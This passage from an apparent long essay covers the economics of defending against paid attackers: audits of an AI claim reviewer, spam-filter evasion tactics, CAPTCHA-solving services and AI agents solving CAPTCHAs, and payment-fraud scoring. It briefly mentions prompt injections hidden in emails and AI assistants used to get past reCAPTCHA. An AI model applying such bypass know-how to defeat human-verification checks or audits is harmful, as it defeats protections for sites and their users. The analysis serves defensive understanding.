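Suppose people check a random 2% of the claims that the AI reviewer approves. They recognise 80% of the frauds they see, and one recognised fraud is enough for the company to close the bypass at once. Each attempt with the bypass then has a chance of

0.60 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.0096

of ending it, because the reviewer must approve the claim, the audit must select it and the auditor must recognise it. The expected reach is 1 / 0.0096, or about 104 attempts. The attacker earns about $12,000 from a search that cost him $50,000, and there is only about a 1% chance that the bypass lasts long enough for him to break even.

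| Share of frauds the auditors recognise | Time to close the bypass | Attempts per day | Expected reach | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | any | 104 | −$38,000 |
| 20% | none | any | 417 | −$3,000 |
| 5% | none | any | 1,667 | $137,000 |
| 80% | 3 days | 100 | 404 | −$5,000 |
| 80% | 3 days | 1,000 | 3,104 | $298,000 |

Searching for a bypass wouldn't be profitable even if the auditors recognised only one fraud in five. But they have to notice something that the AI reviewer misses, so a second AI with the same blind spot would be useless, however many approvals it checked.

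The audit's main weakness is that it is slow. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts a day profits a lot if the company takes three days to read the sample and close the bypass. The company could hold every payment for those three days and cancel the fraudulent ones, but its honest customers would also have to wait for their money.

The audit also costs money and raises false alarms. If the company approves a million honest claims a year and each check costs $4, it pays $80,000 for 20,000 checks. If auditors wrongly flag 1% of the honest claims they check, they raise 200 false alarms, and the company can't rebuild its reviewer after each one. It could instead rebuild only after auditors flag three frauds of the same kind. That would raise the expected reach from 104 to about 313, which is still too low to repay the attacker's search.

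## Spam filtering

Email providers have used software against spam since the late 1990s, and researchers have recorded much of how spammers responded. Their records are among the longest of how paid attackers behave after a machine takes over a task from people.

### From hand-sorting to learned filters

In 1998, spam made up about 10% of email, and people could delete it by hand. By 2007 it was as much as 80%, and a large service such as Hotmail could receive more than a billion spam messages a day. Sorting a billion messages at two seconds each would take about 70,000 people working eight-hour days.

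Many early filters relied on hand-written rules, so they could catch a trick only after someone had noticed it and written a test for it. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, gives a message points for each test it matches and usually treats a total of five or more as spam. One of its tests looks for misspellings of "Viagra".

A learned filter works out its own tests from examples of spam and good mail. The simplest kind, called naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in both and combines the results:

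odds of spam = starting odds × product over all words of P(word | spam) / P(word | good mail)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a message is equally likely to be spam or good mail before the filter reads it. It contains one word that is 50 times as common in spam and one that is 10 times as common in good mail. The odds of spam are then 50 to 10, an 83% chance. If the sender adds another word that is 10 times as common in good mail, the chance drops to 33%. Adding words that are equally common in both makes no difference.

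Microsoft trained its first machine-learning spam filter on mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, and didn't update it for many months. Words like "free" and "money" identified spam for a long time because few spammers had reason to avoid them. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to drop and which harmless ones to add. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day whether a message sent to them was spam, and each answer affected how everybody's mail was filtered.

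*So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reviewed the first tricks aimed at learned spam filters and found that most of them made spam easier to catch. Graham's own filter, which stopped over 99.7% of his spam, gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 98.48% and "V1agra" 99.98%, because "V1agra" hardly ever appears in legitimate mail. He expected only one approach to work, which was rewriting the whole message in ordinary language. Spam software could scramble words, but Graham wrote that "it would take AI" to rewrite an advertisement, so every spammer would have to do it himself.

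AI can now write a different email for each recipient, but the price still matters for spam that earns very little per email. The campaign in Herley's example earned about 0.0008 cents per email. If a model writes an email for 0.2 cents, the spammer has to send each version to about 250 people to cover the cost of writing it, and many copies of one message are easier to catch than a single copy.

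### What happened to individual tricks

Hotmail's engineers measured two tricks that hid words such as "free" from the filter while leaving them readable on the screen. The first replaced ordinary letters with numerical codes. It appeared in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 and had vanished by 2004. Legitimate senders almost never encode ordinary letters, so the filter could treat the codes themselves as a sign of spam. The second trick broke words up with invisible formatting. Spammers could do this in many ways, some hard to detect, and the trick's share of spam rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. Catching the first trick therefore didn't reduce this kind of disguise overall. If no message used both, the total rose from 12% to 15%.

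In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) followed many more tricks over a longer time. They ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six releases of SpamAssassin. For each message, the best match was the release with the most rules that applied to it. The January 2007 release was the best match for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but under 30% of that from 2007.

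SpamAssassin's developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so a release would fall behind even if spammers changed their messages for unrelated reasons. But the new rules in five of the six releases matched less and less spam after they came out, which suggests that spammers noticed them (the sixth was too recent to judge). The releases came between nine months and more than two years apart, whereas Hotmail could train a new filter in an hour. A spammer who found a weakness in SpamAssassin's rules could expect it to last much longer than one in Hotmail's filter.

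Some tactics survived detection and even became more common:

| Sign of spam | First release with a rule for it | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty imitation of a message ID from Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
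| Sending computer gives a name typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Some tactics probably survived partly because they were harder to change. Anyone can stop writing in capitals, but five of the ten survivors that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself. Spammers sent much of their mail from hijacked home computers, which they couldn't easily do without. A single rule also adds only a few points to a message's score, so a spammer could keep a tactic that a rule detected if the rest of the message looked harmless.

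Other spammers hardly adapted. By 2010, almost half of all spam was of a type that the two newest releases caught about 99% of the time. Guerra and colleagues think some spammers relied on old software or still believed old tricks worked. Such spammers resemble the criminals in the work-averse model, who keep using an exploit for as long as it earns enough.

Removing old rules can also weaken a filter. The 2009 release removed 253 of the 636 rules in the previous release. In 2010, the share of spam that best matched the 2007 release rose again. The researchers suspect that spammers had returned to tactics that the newer rules covered badly, which would have spared them the work of finding new ones.

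### One filter for millions of people

Graham argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't guess which words would make a message look innocent, because these are different for everyone. They might be the names of someone's friends or terms from their work. This protects people whose filters are trained on their own mail.

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) tested whether adding words to spam could get it past a personal filter. When he added random words, only 0.04% of the spam got through. When he could see which messages arrived, he found a small set of words that worked, but he had to send 10,000 messages to one person to find them. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) put the retail price of sending spam at just under $80 per million messages, so 10,000 would cost about 80 cents. The campaign in Herley's example had to send 100,000 emails to earn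 that much, so no spammer could afford to spend it on each recipient.

With a shared filter, the same 80 cents could buy access to millions of people, so spammers had good reason to send test messages to their own Hotmail accounts. Some watched those accounts during a campaign and changed their messages when delivery stopped. They could also hire people to solve the CAPTCHAs required for new accounts.

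But a shared filter also learns from more people. If 50 million people receive the same message and one in 100,000 reports it, the provider gets 500 reports. Someone with a personal filter gets no warning before the spam arrives. Large providers also compare new messages with known spam, so a spammer who finds wording that beats the learned filter has to vary every copy without losing whatever made the original work. In the profit formula, testing on a shared filter lowers the cost per victim of finding a bypass, while pooled reports and matching reduce how many people the bypass reaches.

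Reiley and Rao argue in *The Economics of Spam* that economies of scale in blocking spam helped concentrate email among a few providers. This concentration made each remaining filter more valuable to defeat. Spammers also manipulated users' reports about which messages were spam. The blog Conversable Economist (2012) quotes Reiley and Rao on a study by their former colleagues at Yahoo, which found that 63% of "not spam" votes there came from users who had never voted "spam". Honest users would presumably report spam more often than they rescued good mail, so many of these accounts probably belonged to spammers voting for their own messages.

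Graham-Cumming recommends denying spammers any feedback, for instance by not loading remote images, which senders can use to detect when someone opens a message. He also cites experiments by Lowd and Meek in which retraining the filter stopped every attack they tried, even when the attacker had tampered with the training data. Developers have had less success retraining language models against prompt injection. In Graham-Cumming's own test, tampering took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 more spam messages past the filter.

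### Text that people and machines read differently

Many spam tricks exploit the difference between what a person sees on the screen and the underlying characters and formatting that a filter usually processes. If a spammer replaces a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, a person can still read the word, but a simple filter treats it as a new word. Inserting invisible characters has a similar effect.

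Spammers also put the whole advertisement in a picture. Software for reading text in images was too slow to run on mail servers in 2007, so filters could check only the random, harmless words around the picture. When providers blocked images stored on the web, spammers put them inside the email. When providers began to recognise identical images, spammers made each copy slightly different. Each step took spammers some work, and larger emails cost more to send.

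Google reported in 2023 that it had replaced the part of Gmail's spam filter that turns text into numbers. The new component, RETVec, encodes each word from its characters. Google trained it on altered text so that a word and its misspelled version would get similar numbers. Gmail's spam detection rate rose by 38%, false alarms fell by 19.4%, and the filter needed 83% less computing on Google's AI chips.

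The 38% is hard to interpret because Google gives no starting rate. If it means that the filter caught 1.38 times as much spam as before, the old version can't have caught more than 72%. That would be surprisingly low for Gmail as a whole, so the figure may describe only one part of its defences or a difficult subset of mail. Google also doesn't report what spammers did next. (Attackers now also hide prompt injections for AI assistants in emails.)

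A filter that interprets text more as people do makes disguising spam less useful to attackers. It gives less protection against ordinary-looking emails that contain false claims.

### What a spam campaign earned

Kanich and colleagues measured how much money spammers still made despite all these defences. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and replaced the links in some of its messages with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. This let them count the people who tried to buy something, without taking any money or adding to the spam that people received. Herley's example comes from the largest campaign, which advertised a pharmacy.

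| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The researchers also had Storm send the spam to their own test accounts. About 68 in every million messages reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through about 1,310 in a million. These rates are for one campaign over a few weeks, so they don't rank the providers in general, but the big shared filters did stop nearly all of its spam.

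The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,732. At $80 per million, sending the emails would have cost about $27,800, and the spammer would probably have had to give half of his revenue to the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues calculate that anyone paying retail prices for delivery would have needed those prices to be 20 times lower to break even. They suspect that Storm's owners were sending the spam themselves, so their main cost was a few programmers. If they are right, filtering had made spam unprofitable only for people who couldn't run the whole business.

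The customers who remained probably had weaker protection. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective filter, and together they received a lot of spam. People in the United States received the most spam but were the least likely to respond. The researchers attributed such differences between countries mostly to filter quality and how much users knew about spam.

Filtering also made spammers send more. If a filter halves the share of messages that get through, a spammer can compensate by sending twice as many, as long as sending costs almost nothing. Kanich and colleagues think this helped push spam above 120 billion messages a day. If a provider counted only blocked messages, its filter would have appeared to improve each year.

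Blocking the computers that sent spam had similarly mixed results. In the study, 81% of the hijacked computers that sent delivery reports appeared on a widely used blacklist. Those added after they started sending were listed within a median of 1.5 hours. Blacklisting therefore limited each computer's reach, but replacements were cheap, with one network's operator renting out hijacked computers for $3 a month.

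Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam cost Americans almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. They add that the cost would have been much higher without private spending on filters.

### The banks behind the spam

A spammer who sells pills needs a web address, a website, a supplier and a way to take card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced all of these from nearly a billion links in spam from late 2010, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks handled the money. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

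Registration of web addresses was concentrated too, with almost 40% going through a single company. But a spammer could buy a new address for under a dollar and rent a new server for as little as $30 a month. Banks were harder to replace, because opening a new merchant account took days or weeks and few banks would accept spammers. This made payments the bottleneck, much as a shortage of money mules limits what thieves can take from stolen bank accounts. Better filtering would have reduced the number of buyers, but losing a bank would stop all the sales that went through it.

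Makers of brand-name software and drugs bought fakes from the spammers' shops and reported the sellers' merchant accounts to the card networks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and compared 48 accounts that received complaints with 185 that closed without one. Nearly all the accounts with complaints disappeared within 30 days. Their sellers then moved to a different bank in 69% of cases, compared with 45% for accounts without complaints. A forced move could cost a seller more than $1 million, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's income and may keep it.

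The results depended on how thoroughly the companies pursued the sellers. In counterfeit software, they went after every programme and each new account it opened. For 6 of the 16 software accounts with complaints, the researchers could no longer buy anything from the seller after the account closed, compared with 8 of the 44 without complaints. These are small numbers, but messages on criminal forums also described the programmes shutting down. The companies pursued online pharmacies less thoroughly, and the pharmacies mostly survived. The researchers could make no further purchases after the closure of 4 of the 32 pharmacy accounts with complaints, a slightly lower share than for those without complaints.

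Some pharmacies responded by replacing branded drugs with generic ones so that the brand owners had less to complain about. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and the share of drug payments with a false label rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70%. Several also tried to keep out undercover buyers by telephoning new customers or asking for identity documents. These checks caused false alarms, a problem defenders also have, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were still going through.

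### Business email fraud, texts and social media

Pill spam needs millions of recipients, but fraudsters can make more from a single email. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send a payment. CyberScoop reports that the FBI put losses for 2025 at almost $3.05 billion, mostly through wire transfers. This was the second most costly category after investment fraud, and more than ten times the $282 million the FBI lists for card and cheque fraud.

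Criminals can put more work into each email when a successful one brings in a large payment. Suppose one fraudulent request in 10,000 succeeds and brings in $50,000. Each email then earns $5 on average, about 600,000 times as much as an email in the pharmacy campaign, so the criminal can afford to research the company and write to one person. Such a message also gives a shared filter less evidence, since there may be no other copies to compare it with, no other recipients to report it and no website to recognise.

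Many scams now start outside email altogether. Among people who told the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, that they had lost money to fraud in 2025, 28% said that it began on social media, 10% by email and 7% by text. A further 31% named a website or app. Reported losses to scams that began on social media rose every year:

| Year | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $261 million |
| 2021 | $789 million |
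| 2022 | $1.2 billion |
| 2023 | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion |
| 2025 | $2.1 billion |

Across all reports, including those without a loss, email was the most common way for scammers to contact people in 2023 and 2024, according to the FTC. Text messages overtook it in 2025, as The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports. But texts came behind email in reports of actual losses, which suggests that people ignore most scam texts.

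### Separating filters from other causes

There is good evidence that filters changed spammers' tactics. Hotmail's engineers saw a trick disappear shortly after they began to detect it, and several SpamAssassin rules had the same effect. Filters also kept most pharmacy spam out of inboxes at the large providers, which reduced its revenue.

Total spam volume is a poorer guide to the effect of filters. When one big spammer went out of business in 2009 after a takedown, global email traffic fell by a third, according to Conversable Economist. Anyone who looked only at volume might have wrongly credited filters with the drop.

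It is much harder to say how many criminals left email because of filters. The large providers already blocked nearly all of the pharmacy campaign in 2008, but losses on social media grew eightfold between 2020 and 2025. If filters had driven that growth, most of it should have come earlier. The FTC points to other causes. Scammers on social media can choose victims based on their posts, take over accounts to reach the owners' friends, and buy advertisements targeted by age or interest. Business email fraud also pays so well that criminals would have had reason to try it even if spam had remained easy.

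Fraud reports may give a misleading picture of where losses occur. The FTC cites a study in which under 5% of fraud victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If victims on social media became more likely to report, losses would seem to move there even if nothing else changed. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) shows that the bureau's complaint centre received just over a million complaints in 2025, up from about 50,000 in 2001. Some of that increase must reflect more people being online and more people knowing where to complain.

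The two-channel illustration shows why a fall in email crime doesn't prove that better filters caused it. Let A be email and B social media. If attackers have a fixed budget, their effort on email drops from 50 units to 20 when better filters make email half as easy to exploit. It drops by the same amount when filters stay the same and social media becomes twice as easy to exploit. But the return per unit of effort on email falls from 1.41 to 1.12 in the first case and rises to 2.24 in the second, because attackers keep only their best email opportunities when social media becomes easier. The FBI and the FTC count complaints and losses but not the effort behind them, so their figures don't show which explanation is right.

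## CAPTCHAs

Some people want thousands of free online accounts, often to send spam. A site could check every new account by hand, but at 30 seconds each, 100,000 sign-ups a day would take about 100 full-time employees. A CAPTCHA leaves the checking to software, which sets and marks a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, such as reading distorted letters.

Attackers responded to CAPTCHAs by hiring people to solve them. A CAPTCHA tests whether a human solved the puzzle, but not whether that human is the one who wants the account. A spammer's program can send each puzzle to a solving service, where a worker types the answer within seconds.

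### Hired solvers

For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight solving services, signed up as workers for two of them, and interviewed the owner of a service, whom they call Mr E. In the earliest job advertisement they found, from September 2006, workers asked for about $10 per 1,000 puzzles. Typical pay fell to $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and 75 cents in 2010, when some workers earned 50 cents. Anyone who can type can do the work from anywhere, so recruiting shifted from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The cheapest services charged customers $1 per 1,000, while one charged $20.

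Workers at most CAPTCHA-solving services got 86% to 89% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. They could also learn new puzzles. In December 2009, Microsoft began asking visitors to one of its sites to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. Five weeks later, a solving service added that puzzle to its price list at $4 per 1,000, twice its usual rate, and its workers solved 46.5% of the researchers' test puzzles.

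### Why labour beat software

Motoyama and his co-authors compared hired labour at 50 cents per 1,000 with a program that costs $10,000 to develop and almost nothing to run, and that solves 30% of puzzles. Each puzzle the program solves saves $0.0005 in wages, and a failed attempt saves nothing, so to recover its cost it needs

$10,000 / $0.0005 = 20 million solved puzzles

20 million / 0.30 ≈ 67 million attempts

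At the 2006 wage of $10 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, the software would have broken even after about 3.3 million attempts. Cheap labour therefore made software a much worse investment. In the general bypass formula, the gain from each success was only the wage saved, however much the account was worth.

A program was also unlikely to keep working for 67 million attempts. In December 2009 a blog reported that a program could solve puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a service that many websites share. Within 40 days reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles, and nobody updated the program. To pay for itself in that time, a $10,000 program would have had to solve 500,000 puzzles a day, about half of what Motoyama and colleagues thought the whole industry could solve.

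When a site invents a new kind of CAPTCHA, attackers have to adapt their software to recognise it, just as spam filters have to adapt to new spam. The site can also detect a weak solving program, because the share of correct answers drops. Mr E had tried such software and called it "a big waste of time".

### A price per account

Since hired people could solve almost any puzzle, the researchers concluded that a CAPTCHA was better understood as a cost than as a barrier. At $1 per 1,000, it adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each account. If each email earned about a thousandth of a cent, as in the Storm pharmacy campaign, a spammer had to send about 100 messages from an account to recover the cost of the puzzle. At $10 per 1,000 he would have needed 1,000 messages, and at 10 cents only 10. (The researchers warn that the revenue figure comes from a single study of a different kind of spam.)

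A site can therefore make spamming unprofitable by closing each account before its hundredth message, and it can save more expensive checks for accounts that get close to that point. Google, for instance, began to ask for a code sent by text message, but only after suspicious behaviour such as several sign-ups from one internet address. Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, then became hard to find at any price. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests phone numbers were much scarcer than people willing to solve puzzles.

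Krebs on Security (2012) reported that one large CAPTCHA-solving service was charging 70 cents to $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. In a comment under the article, Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the 2010 study of such services, described a CAPTCHA as a filter that removes criminals with inefficient businesses, which leaves fewer cases for more expensive checks.

By this reasoning, CAPTCHAs priced out attackers who earned less than about a tenth of a cent per puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues suggest that this was enough to protect many little-read blogs from comment spam. But nobody has counted the attackers who gave up, and records from solving services cover only those who kept paying.

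### Who kept paying

Demand was concentrated on a few targets. Of the puzzles the researchers received as workers, the five most common types made up 76% on one service and 91% on the other. Microsoft's puzzles alone accounted for 26% and 43%. Mr E had thousands of customers, but he said that 5 to 10 of them generated 75% of his traffic. A CAPTCHA favours large operations like these, which can spread their other costs over many accounts and still profit after paying to have the puzzles solved.

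*C-FRAME* (Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues) repeated the exercise in 2023 with four worker accounts on two services. Over 92 days it recorded 425,257 requests to solve puzzles on 1,417 sites. About 255,000 of these (60%) were for Twitter, mostly to create fake accounts. FunCaptcha, one brand of puzzle, accounted for 84% of requests, largely because Twitter used it. reCAPTCHA accounted for another 15%, spread across far more sites.

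Many other customers wanted something scarce. Nguyen and colleagues saw bursts of requests when tickets for Taylor Swift and Coldplay concerts went on sale, and others aimed at visa appointments and payouts from legal settlements. Some delivery drivers used bots to claim jobs before their colleagues. A ticket tout who makes $100 reselling a ticket could buy at least 25,000 solved puzzles with that profit at the 2023 price of $1 to $4 per 1,000, so the price won't deter him, although a CAPTCHA can still slow his program down.

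Trend Micro's *Abusing Web Services Using Automated CAPTCHA-Breaking Services and Residential Proxies* describes a raffle that gave winners the right to buy digital artworks for 0.108 ether, a cryptocurrency. Some of the works later resold for as much as 5 ether. Trend Micro saw many requests to solve the CAPTCHA on the raffle's registration page.

The CAPTCHA-solving trade has probably grown a lot since 2010. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that solving services earn between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year. At $2 per 1,000 puzzles, even the lower figure would pay for more than 6 million a day, compared with about a million in 2010.

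### The return to software

By 2014 software could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, so many sites switched to picture puzzles, such as picking out every square with a traffic light. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared the best published programs with 1,400 people who solved 14,000 puzzles.

| Puzzle | Time, people | Correct, people | Time, software | Correct, software |
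|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The software figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little. The accuracy for people on distorted text measures how often they agreed with one another, and it counts differences in capitalization as disagreement. But a test no longer distinguishes people from software if software passes it at least as often as people do.

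Sites could still defeat programs trained on one kind of puzzle by switching to another, but general AI models don't need training on each kind. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an agent that solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types, without special training for any of them. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed reCAPTCHA's picture test 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. The best agent in *Open CaptchaWorld* scored 40%, compared with 93.3% for people. Developers have since released much stronger models.

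At first these agents cost too much to replace hired workers. *Oedipus* (2024) put the cost of solving puzzles that require reasoning at $3.10 to $13.10 per 100, depending on the model. The agent that Teoh and his co-authors built cost about $2.40 per 100, still at least six times the price of human labour.

| Year | Who or what solves the puzzles | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Hired people (wages) | about $10 |
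| 2010 | Hired people (wages) | $0.50–$1 |
| 2010 | Solving services (price to customers) | $1–$20 |
| 2023 | Solving services | $1–$4 |
| 2024 | Commercial AI models, reasoning puzzles | $31–$131 |
| 2025 | General AI agent | $24 |
| 2026 | Solving services, using people, software or both | $0.10–$5 |
| 2026 | Free AI models on a laptop | no fee |

The free models in the last row come from *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026). On an ordinary laptop, the paper's system passed 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions. It solved only 58% of one type of puzzle and 43.5% of the other in offline tests, but a visitor who fails one puzzle usually gets another. With a 58% chance each time, three independent tries would give a 93% chance of at least one success. *Robot Visions* also found that someone with no technical skill could get past reCAPTCHA by giving an AI assistant instructions in plain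 English.

AI also weakens the argument that a site can easily make a program obsolete. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) tested a solver that keeps learning from the puzzles it encounters. Altering the pictures to fool the solver's fast recognition program cut that program's accuracy from 83% to zero, but accuracy recovered to 65% after retraining without human help. In a simulated year in which the site changed its alterations monthly, the solver recovered each time. Altering pictures is a weaker test than introducing a completely new kind of puzzle, though the solver also learned to recognise new kinds of object, typically after one or two puzzles.

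Some puzzles stayed hard for AI for longer. *COGNITION* (2025) found that models as recent as GPT-5 often failed to click on objects in the right order, mark an exact spot or add up dice. A site that uses only such puzzles will raise attackers' costs for a while, but attackers can still hire people to solve them.

Attackers can still hire people to solve CAPTCHAs, and *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) puts the price at $1 to $4 per 1,000. At that price, most customers would gain little from software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program costs $1,000 to set up and maintain and solves 90% of puzzles. Compared with labour at $1 per 1,000, it would pay for itself after about 1.1 million attempts. A spammer who needs 10,000 accounts would do better to spend $10 on labour, but a solving service or one of its biggest customers could recover the $1,000 quickly.

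Some CAPTCHA-solving services seem to have switched from human workers to software. When Ousat and colleagues tested seven services, two answered reCAPTCHA's picture test in 4 to 11 seconds, while several others took 40 to 90 seconds. People in the 2023 study needed 15 to 26 seconds for this kind of test, so the fastest services are probably using software.

### From puzzles to reputations

All seven services passed reCAPTCHA's picture test in all 100 of their trials. By then, many sites had stopped relying on puzzles alone. A newer version, reCAPTCHA v3, shows no puzzle and scores each visit from 0 to 1 based on the visitor's behaviour and browser. By default, a site accepts scores above 0.5. Ousat and his co-authors found one of four major anti-bot systems on 35,786 of the websites they examined, and 67% of those sites used v3.

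The services did much worse against v3, passing 23% of the time on average. Three never passed, and the best passed 63% of the time. The costs differ less than those rates suggest, because even if the best service charged its top price of $3 per 1,000 and billed for failures, 1,000 successes would cost less than $5. That is too much for some spammers, but it would not deter a ticket tout unless the site also blocked him after a few failures.

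Cloudflare's Turnstile mainly checks whether the visitor's browser looks genuine. Six of the seven services offered to bypass it, and all six succeeded every time, so a device check can fail as completely as a picture puzzle.

The reCAPTCHA v3 score depended heavily on the visitor's Google account. In experiments by Ousat and colleagues, two AI agents failed all 20 attempts when they used a fresh browser or a newly created account. With a long-established account and its usual browser, they passed at least 18 of 20. They passed because Google trusted the account's history, not because they had become better at imitating people.

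Attackers who used to buy answers now have a reason to acquire accounts with a good history. These accounts take longer to produce than puzzle answers, but each can be used for many visits. Ousat and colleagues found that, once they had a trusted account, v3 added no measurable cost to each attempt. How much this helps an attacker depends on how long the account stays trusted under heavy use, and their 20 attempts are too few to tell.

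Phone checks work similarly, tying each account to something harder to get in bulk than a solved puzzle. But many sites still show a picture puzzle when the score is inconclusive. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link, since a bot with a poor score may only have to solve the kind of puzzle that free software already passes.

### What honest users pay

CAPTCHAs burden honest visitors more than attackers. A picture puzzle takes a visitor 15 to 26 seconds, which is worth 3 to 5 cents at the US minimum wage, while an attacker can buy the answer for 0.1 to 0.4 cents. Harder puzzles add to the burden on visitors. People took about 18 to 20 seconds on hCaptcha's easy setting and 32 on its difficult one, and their accuracy fell from 81% to 71%. Solving time also rose with age by an average of 0.09 seconds per year, or 3.6 seconds between ages 20 and 60.

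Some people leave a site rather than solve a CAPTCHA. United Nations University cites a sign-up form whose completion rate rose from 48% to 64% after its owner replaced the CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection, though other sites may see a smaller effect. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 30% of participants quit before the end even though they were being paid. They had to solve ten puzzles, but few real sites require that many.

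hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, argues that puzzles remain useful because they slow attacks down and make them more expensive. The test of solving services gives this some support. Only two of the seven offered to solve hCaptcha's puzzles, and on the difficult setting one of them failed 42% of the time. The two services charged about $2 to $3 per 1,000, though, so the extra cost would deter only attackers who earn very little from each account.

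Invisible checks spare most visitors the puzzle but reduce their privacy somewhat. According to United Nations University, reCAPTCHA collects people's browsing history, among other things. Invisible checks may also be unfair to people who have a new account or clear their browsing data, because a short history makes an honest visitor look more like a bot. Giving these visitors a picture puzzle as a second chance gives bots one too. Asking for a phone number instead keeps out more bots, but also excludes anyone who has no phone or doesn't want to share the number.

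## Payment fraud

Banks also have to stop fraudulent payments without refusing genuine ones, which can leave customers unable to pay. Analysts used to look for fraud by reviewing unusual transactions, often after the money had gone. Card companies began using neural networks to score payments for fraud risk in the early 1990s, and software now makes almost all decisions about whether to approve a payment.

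### From analysts to scores

Cards issued in the EU and a few neighbouring countries were used for about 111 billion payments in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. Checking each payment for 30 seconds would take about half a million full-time analysts. Only one payment in 6,500 was fraudulent, so the analysts would spend nearly all their time on honest customers.

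A scoring model learns from past payments that the bank now knows were fraudulent or genuine. It looks at the amount, time, place, device and recipient of a new payment and compares them with the customer's habits. Some banks add data on how the customer types or handles the phone, or warnings from other banks. The resulting score is an estimate of p, the probability of fraud. If L is the loss from approving a fraud and H the cost of refusing an honest customer, the bank should refuse when

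p × L > (1 − p) × H

or, rearranged, when p is greater than H / (H + L).

Suppose each wrongful refusal costs the bank £10. The bank should then refuse a £200 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 5%, but a £20 payment only if it is above 33%. A thief with a stolen card can therefore look much more suspicious and still succeed if he keeps his purchases small.

Even a good model raises many false alarms because fraud is so rare. If it catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000, it flags about eight honest payments for every fraud. Banks therefore usually block or hold only the payments with the highest risk scores, ask the customer to confirm those in the middle, and approve the rest. Staff deal with large transfers on hold, customers who dispute a refusal, and accounts that seem to be receiving stolen money.

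Bank staff also deal with customers who seem to be acting on a criminal's instructions. In these cases, a person may notice something that isn't in the payment data. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking trade body, describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters. They came back to their branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. Staff called the police, who arrested the roofers. Calls like this one saved customers £58.8 million in 2025, or about £4,900 per call.

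### From counterfeit cards to online purchases

Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in shops and cash machines. A chip prevents this because it holds a secret that a copier can't read. Britain had largely switched to chips and PINs by 2006, but criminals could still use copies of British cards in countries without chips. UK Finance attributes the fall in counterfeit fraud since 2008 to chips in Britain and their later spread abroad. The US switched much later. In October 2015, its card networks began charging counterfeit losses to whichever of the shop or bank had not adopted chips.

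These are the figures for British cards since 2016. A remote purchase is one made online, by phone or by post.

| Year | Counterfeit losses | Remote purchase losses | Average loss per remote case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | £301 |
| 2017 | £24.2m | £408.4m | £292 |
| 2018 | £16.3m | £506.4m | £247 |
| 2019 | £12.8m | £470.2m | £218 |
| 2020 | £8.7m | £452.6m | £187 |
| 2021 | £4.7m | £412.5m | £170 |
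| 2022 | £4.7m | £395.7m | £178 |
| 2023 | £4.7m | £360.5m | £169 |
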